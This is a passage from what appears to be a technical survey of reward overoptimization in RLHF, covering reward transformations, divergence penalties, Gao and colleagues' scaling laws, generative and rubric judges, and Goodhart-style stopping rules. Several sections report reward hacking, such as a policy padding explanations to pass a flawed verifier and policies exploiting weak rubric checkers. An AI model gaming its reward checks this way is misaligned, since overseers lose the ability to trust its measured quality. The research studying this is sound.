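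Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference near the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. They varied the penalty weight and compared policies at equal divergence from the base. Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every divergence, according to two separate judge models. At about the same divergence, they also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores and used fewer known shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Comparing at equal divergence makes this good evidence that curvature mattered, because rescaling the reward would only have moved the policy along the same curve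 of win rate against divergence.

Their ablations also fit the theory. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because r_ref is constant for each prompt and cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref hurt performance. Preference comparisons don't determine the constant in each prompt's rewards, so without a reference the log-sigmoid may flatten too early on one prompt and too late on another.

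The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The two responses' original scores have the same total, but the transformed scores favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This is why transforming both rewards before adding them improved even best-of-n, which is unaffected by any increasing transformation of a single reward.

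Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the preference probability itself as the reward instead of its logarithm. Their centred sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))), lies between 0 and 1. It is steepest where the score equals that of a reference response from the starting model, which is roughly where training begins. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data, with a β of 0.005, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the results against the starting model:

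| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and spread | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
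| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

These results don't separate curvature from scale as cleanly, because all the runs used the same β. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear apart from drift in the running values, yet it did nearly as well as the centred sigmoid. Standardizing is also linear, but it failed, probably because the range of the scores is several times their standard deviation. Dividing by the range therefore shrinks the reward more, which is equivalent to using a larger β. The centred sigmoid also shrinks the reward. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so it makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the original scores. The win rate also improved when Fu and colleagues trained on the original scores but raised β from 0.01 to 0.1.

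Fu and colleagues instead argue that large rewards make it hard for PPO's critic to predict returns, and that a bounded reward keeps the critic stable. They found that bounding the reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also cancels the scale of the reward, which could also explain the smaller benefit.

Results on other models were mixed. With the original score, PPO collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the centred sigmoid kept Llama's win rate above 0.6. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with both rewards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

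Another approach keeps only the order of the reward model's scores. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace each response's score with the share of the base policy's responses that score lower, counting ties as half. In the example with A, B and C, the new scores are 0.995, 0.895 and 0.40 whether B originally scored 0.8 or 0.2. With β at 0.25, the best policy is about (0.05, 0.60, 0.35) in both cases. Two rewards that rank the responses the same way now lead to the same behaviour, but the gaps between the new scores depend on how common each response was before training, which need not reflect how good it is.

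Best-of-n behaves like an optimizer with a KL penalty and a reward whose curvature is fixed in advance. If no responses tie, it returns y with probability proportional to q(y)F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the share of base responses that score below y. The tilting formula gives exactly this policy when the reward is ln F(y) and β is 1/(n − 1).

### Other objectives that amount to a new reward

A trainer can also change the curvature without touching the reward, by choosing a different penalty. The ordinary KL penalty averages ln(p/q) over the trained policy's responses. The forward KL penalty averages ln(q/p) over the base policy's responses instead. It charges heavily for abandoning a common response but very little for making a rare one common. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, show that its optimum is

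p(y) = β q(y)/(λ − R(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting this equal to the tilting formula shows that the forward penalty on R has the same optimum as the ordinary penalty on the reward −β ln(λ − R) plus a constant. This transformation is increasing and convex, so it keeps the order of the responses but stretches the gaps near the top.

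They derive similar transformations for the whole family of f-divergences, which measure distance by averaging a function of p/q. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that recent experiments have tried several of these in place of the ordinary KL penalty. Using the Pearson χ² divergence, which averages (p/q − 1)² over the base policy, as the penalty compresses the gaps between the highest rewards.

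The same approach works when the trainer wants the best of several samples to be good, instead of each one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses, minus an ordinary KL penalty on the policy. They found that its optimum is again an exponential tilt, with R replaced by

S(R) = k × the integral of F*(u)ᵏ⁻¹ over all u up to R,

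where F*(u) is the probability that a response from the optimal policy scores at most u. A gain in reward counts for more if it lifts a response above most of the others, because only then is the response likely to be the best of the k.

For A, B and C, with rewards (1, 0.8, 0), a β of 0.25 and the same base policy as before, these objectives lead to quite different policies:

| Objective | Equivalent reward under the ordinary KL penalty | A | B | C |
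|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Forward KL penalty | 1.36, 0.40, 0 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pearson χ² penalty | 0.34, 0.30, 0 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| max@4 with ordinary KL penalty | 0.81, 0.32, 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Some trainers may use the forward penalty without intending to. At each token, GRPO's usual estimator gives the right value of the ordinary KL divergence on average, but Zhang and Ba, citing earlier work, note that its gradient is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. Training with this estimator may therefore favour rare, high-reward tokens more than the stated objective would.

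When answers are simply right or wrong, max@k becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For a success rate of p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, whose slope is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Matrenok and colleagues prove that optimizing pass@k with a KL penalty is the same as multiplying the ordinary reward by this slope, evaluated at the optimal success rate. With k = 4 and β = 0.25 as before, the multiplier is 0.16 on a prompt that the base policy solves half the time, and the optimal success rate is 66%, compared with 98% under the ordinary reward. On a prompt that it solves 1% of the time, the multiplier is 1.01, and the optimal success rate is 37%, compared with 36%. Pass@k mainly reduces the reward on the easy prompt, where a 66% success rate is enough for at least one of four attempts to succeed about 99% of the time.

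The multiplier differs between prompts, so pass@k can rank policies differently from the average success rate, even though both score right answers above wrong ones on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues had already proved more generally that, for any procedure that selects or combines a model's responses after training, some transformed reward under an ordinary KL penalty yields the policy with the highest win rate after subtracting the penalty. With transformations designed for best-of-n and for its opposite, where an attacker picks the worst of n responses, they improved win rates by up to 3–8%.

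The right transformation generally depends on the base policy and the optimum, so a trainer can't write it down in advance. Matrenok and colleagues estimate it before training from a fixed set of the base model's answers. In their mathematics and programming experiments, ordinary training on the transformed reward, with one answer at a time, matched a method that optimizes groups of k answers directly, but needed only a fraction of the samples.

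## What overoptimization experiments measured

Overoptimization experiments show directly that a reward model trained on comparisons does not rank policies as the true reward does. The policy at the peak of the gold reward has a higher gold reward and a lower proxy reward than a policy from later in optimization, so the two rewards rank this pair in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' theorem already implied that such pairs exist. The experiments measured how far an optimizer gets before it reaches such a pair, and how much gold reward it gains on the way. Both depend on the optimizer and how hard it optimizes, so the proxy's usefulness does too. The same reward model can be more useful for picking the best of 100 responses than the best of 60,000.

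### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurements in 2022, using the 6-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller proxies introduced earlier. The gold model scored pairs of responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, trained the proxies on 90% of them, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO separately. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

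Smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. On any single prompt, the gold score fluctuates as the number of responses grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

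### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α mainly sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly that gain erodes. Both vary with the optimizer and the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested fitted or extrapolated worse.

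The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

For a numerical illustration, take invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning:

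| KL divergence (nats) | n that produces it | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 55 | about 10²⁴ | out of reach | 0.74 |
| 200 | out of reach | out of reach | 0.50 |

Gold reward peaks at 4 nats with best-of-n and at 55 nats with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the peak would be at 20 nats, with a gold reward of only 0.54.

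Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The new gold scores matched the formula's predictions. The researchers had less success predicting proxy scores, which rise almost in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to extrapolate well. A trainer usually sees only the proxy score, even though the gold score was easier to predict.

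### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a smaller β with the same α makes the peak later and higher. Gao and colleagues left out of the fits two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

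More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. Above about 2,000, all proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

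Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, which is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Because only two policy sizes were tested, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

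The curve for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a trainer splits a run into k rounds and trains a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. In the illustration above, four rounds would add about 1.0 to the peak value of 0.74. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but left testing it to later work.

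### Equal divergence is not equal optimization

The two optimizers use divergence very differently. For best-of-n, the formula given earlier depends on n alone. To see why, let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the kept responses:

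KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n over the kept responses. The reward has dropped out of the formula. Without ties, selecting with a useless proxy uses up exactly as much divergence as selecting with a perfect one.

In PPO without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and Gao and colleagues found that both the gain and the later decline took far more divergence than with best-of-n. They point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization. A small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. In the illustration, a budget of 10 nats is therefore far past the peak for best-of-n and well short of it for PPO.

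The proxy score is a better basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The two methods' gold rewards look much more alike when plotted against it, although some difference remains. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward.

The KL penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping did. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but with no measurable gain in gold reward.

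The choice of penalty can still determine whether a run stays in the useful range. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of a policy's randomness. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, runs with a well-chosen KL penalty stayed stable. With an entropy bonus of any size, all three models soon overoptimized.

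Lower learning rates helped two of the models. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without a bonus. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was also stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every bonus tested, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its starting point. It overoptimized at KL divergences that had done the other two models little harm, so a safe KL budget for one model may be unsafe for another.

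Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as a policy drifts away from its base and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less likely. The bonus pulls the policy towards making all responses equally likely, which for text means writing gibberish. They also tried reversing the sign of the bonus, which prevented overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had a single run, so the middle model's odd position may be partly due to chance.

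### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment methods, such as DPO, also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model. They trained the same three sizes of Pythia model on the same summarization task with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of the penalty weight β for each method. As β fell and the divergence grew, the win rate, judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell under all three methods.

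With weaker penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse as training went on. IPO was less prone to this than the other two. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its base policy and overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. This differs from the earlier PPO result for policy size. A likely reason is that in direct alignment the policy also defines the reward (DPO scores a response by β ln(p/q)), so a larger model is both a larger policy and a larger reward model.

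The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well as their curve. The experiments therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rates, but they can't establish which of these two formulas is right.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether models that wrote better summaries more often gave the preferred response a higher implicit reward. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relation for IPO, but it disappeared when they compared only models of the same size.

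### How much optimization the data can support

The earlier experiments left open how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for this and tested it. Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A trainer learns about the rewards only through M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and may move the policy at most K nats from a base policy that ignores the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

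σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of two limits applies, and the proof derives each separately. The limit from divergence rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the base policy. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

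gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from data follows from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The trainer learns nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The trainer therefore can't do better than someone who knows the true reward of every compared response that suits the prompt, at most about 2pM of them, and picks the best. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. If we allow for the case where no compared response suits the prompt, the limit becomes σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

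This ceiling is nearly attainable. Aouad and colleagues spend all M comparisons on about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their complete order. The policy then draws a random group of about eᴷ suitable responses from among them and picks the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n with n = eᴷ, and it costs less than K nats. For large budgets the gain approaches

σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

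log √M is half of log M, so the construction falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons grows. The gain therefore grows as it does without noise, though the pattern may take more data to appear.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If every response suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Raising it another 10% would take about 16 times as many comparisons. The law also suggests that the budget K should grow in step with ln(pM), since a smaller budget leaves some of the data unused and a larger one adds little.

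The theory predicts a plateau at that point, not a decline. Its proxy is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy and gold rewards are always equal, and a larger budget can't lower either. Neither property is guaranteed for trained reward models.

Aouad and colleagues used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy. For each proxy, they measured the gold reward at many values of n, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the peak. They then fitted a straight line to the peaks of ten proxies as a function of √(ln M), and repeated the fit with ln M, √M and M.

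They also checked whether the law depends on clean labels or on the optimizer. For the noisy runs, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. As a second optimizer, they applied exponential tilting to the same responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains, for some of the settings:

| Proxy and labels | Optimizer | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
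|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

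The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because the two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Plotted against ln M over that range, √(ln M) departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the larger proxies with clean labels but showed no difference for the smallest proxy. For the 0.6-billion proxy with noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better. The case for √(ln M) therefore rests largely on the theory, whose assumption of normally distributed rewards is only approximate. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores all had a longer tail on the low side.

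Best-of-n and tilting agree closely in every setting, but both only reweight the same responses from the base policy, so their agreement doesn't show how policy-gradient training would behave. That method uses divergence very differently, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing it to later work. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as M increased, so some of the benefit of more data may come from more varied prompts.

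### Judges that write verdicts

Some recent reward models are language models that read two responses and write down which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that had learned from readers' votes on Reddit stories. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then supplied the preferences for training a story-writing policy with an online form of DPO, which compares fresh responses from the current policy.

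Judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with them were usually worse. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. The uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in five settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

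Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on checklist-based rewards, offers a possible reason: a proxy's usefulness depends on how well it tells apart the best responses, which its overall error rate may not reveal.

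Overoptimization is clear in some of the runs. When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked much sooner, around step 130.

Other runs never reached that stage, and for them the danger was too little optimization. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.002, and the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Larger judges also helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In a fit to the 16 main runs, doubling a verdict-only judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. The fit used six coefficients for only 16 runs, so it may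 not predict other runs.

### Checklists and exact rewards

For many open-ended tasks, a language model checks which criteria a response meets on a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong checker. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics.

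With the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected, measured every 25 steps, climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The checkers also led to different results on a separate medical benchmark. The model's score peaked at step 200 under the weak checker and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong checker it was still improving at the end.

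The true reward can rise even as the share of undeserved credit grows. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that correctness falls only when the loss from a rising share of wrongly accepted answers exceeds the gain from accepting more answers. Suppose a verifier first accepts 40% of a model's answers, with 10% of those wrong, and later accepts 80%, with 30% of those wrong. The share of all answers that are both correct and accepted rises from 36% to 56%. If the verifier then accepts 90% but half of those are wrong, that share falls to 45%.

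*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) needed no gold model because a program could calculate the true reward exactly. The experiment used rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. The true reward fell if the model left out relevant features or cited irrelevant ones. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning, and 150 steps of training on the true reward raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

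They then trained the model with flawed verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. With a verifier that checked only the final decision, nearly every answer earned full reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps, and the true reward ended at 0.714. A verifier that only confused a few similar features rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one. It did little or no harm, and the true reward ended at 0.844 and 0.806 in the two runs.

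In ten further runs with other models and settings, training on the verifier that invited padding always produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and in seven of them the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much to predict. Arunkumar and colleagues confirmed that overoptimization is not an artefact of learned gold models, but their results give little reason to expect a scaling law's coefficients to hold in other settings.

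### What a gold model cannot show

When the gold reward is itself a model, a falling gold score shows that the gold and proxy scores have diverged, and people might agree with either. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Human labellers may, for instance, choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. The gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies. If models with the same architecture make the same errors, a policy can exploit those errors without lowering the gold score, and the experiment will underestimate the damage.

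*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger gold judge every 20 steps, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. A bias that changes as the policy changes is a harder problem. A gold model is trained on ordinary responses, but late in its training, when the experiment relies most on the gold score, the policy may write responses unlike any of them.

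Two of the studies checked their reference against another one, with discouraging results. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, no clear advantage, although the gold judge had rated that side well ahead. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line, yet the gold judge had rated them highly.

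Mahmoud and colleagues found that, after training with the strong checker on medical questions, the three panel models' preference between the trained model and the original depended on whether they used the rubrics. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content.

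## When limiting optimization protects against reward errors

In many of these experiments the true reward rose and then fell, but in some it never fell. Stopping early helps only if the true reward would have fallen later. Otherwise it sacrifices true reward. Whether the true reward eventually falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

### Why the true reward can turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall geometrically. A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, usually with many dimensions, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. For one prompt with three possible responses, the polytope is a triangle with the corners "always A", "always B" and "always C", and every other point is a mixture of these.

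Each reward has a direction in this solid in which its return rises fastest. The angle between two rewards' directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when both rewards give the same policy ranking.

Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 0.8, 1 and 0, but the proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. Subtracting each reward's average of 0.6 gives the directions (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) for the true reward and (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) for the proxy, which are 22° apart. An optimizer that starts with equal probabilities and follows the proxy's steepest ascent moves probability away from C, two thirds of it to A and one third to B. This also raises the true return, as steepest ascent on the proxy always does in the interior when the angle is below 90°.

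This stretch ends when C's probability reaches zero, with A at 5/9 and B at 4/9. By then the true return has risen from 0.6 to 0.89. The optimizer is now at an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy return further only by moving probability from B to A. As it does, the proxy return rises from 0.91 to 1 while the true return falls to 0.8.

In larger environments, the path hits many boundaries and changes direction at each one. The true return can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to that boundary. In the example, these angles are 22° and 11°. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Late in a run, the path is almost perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so a small disagreement between the rewards is enough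 to make the true return fall.

Real training follows this path only roughly. A softmax policy, for instance, never quite reaches a boundary, so it turns gradually.

To see how often the true return falls as a proxy is optimized, they ran simulations in grids, trees and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended in more and more of the other to make ten proxies. They then computed entropy-regularized and Boltzmann-rational policies at increasing levels of optimization. The true return fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger and earlier falls, while the number of states made no detectable difference. Because the rewards were drawn at random, the 19.3% doesn't indicate how often a designed or learned reward would fail.

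### A stopping rule and its price

Someone who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can stop before any fall. The rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ whose next step satisfies

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy return, the denominator is the distance between the two occupancy measures, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction increases the proxy return by cos φ × ‖R₁‖ per unit of distance. The step can lower a true reward within an angle θ of the proxy only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently, cos φ < sin θ.

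In the example, the proxy gains 0.75 per unit of distance inside the triangle and 0.14 along the edge. With θ at 22°, the threshold is 0.28, so the rule stops at the edge, where the true return is highest. The paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed. As printed, a run that starts inside the polytope would stop before its first step.

The rule requires a bound θ on the angle and the occupancy measures of successive policies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expensive true evaluations, such as expert judgements. Occupancy measures can be computed in small environments and estimated by simulation, with some noise, in larger ones. If θ is too small, the true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule, whereas a θ that is too large only makes optimization stop too soon.

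With a correct θ, the rule prevented every fall in true return in the simulations, but it also gave up some true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff. The loss was very uneven, and half of the runs in the random environments lost almost nothing. The rule loses reward because it guards against every true reward within θ of the proxy. If A, B and C were truly worth 1, 0.6 and 0, which is only 12° from the proxy, stopping at the edge would give 0.82 and continuing would give 1. In about four fifths of the simulations the true return never fell, so stopping early could only lose reward.

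When the angle is zero, the policy rankings agree, so stopping early gives no protection. The threshold is also zero, so under the rule, the run continues until no gain remains.

### Random error shrinks the gain without reversing it

A proxy can be very inaccurate and still never cause true quality to fall. Suppose the true quality V of a model's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error X with the same distribution. A response with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because on average half of any high score is error. This is called regressional error, and Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

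| n in best-of-n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | True quality with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 responses widens the gap between score and quality from 1.77 to 2.29, but quality still rises. Stopping because the gap was growing would end a run that was still improving.

The same holds under a KL penalty, where the tilting factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same true quality as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β. The error only makes the policy move further from its base than necessary, with twice the divergence in this case.

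### Errors with heavy tails

Independent error stops being harmless when extreme values are too common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under such a distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

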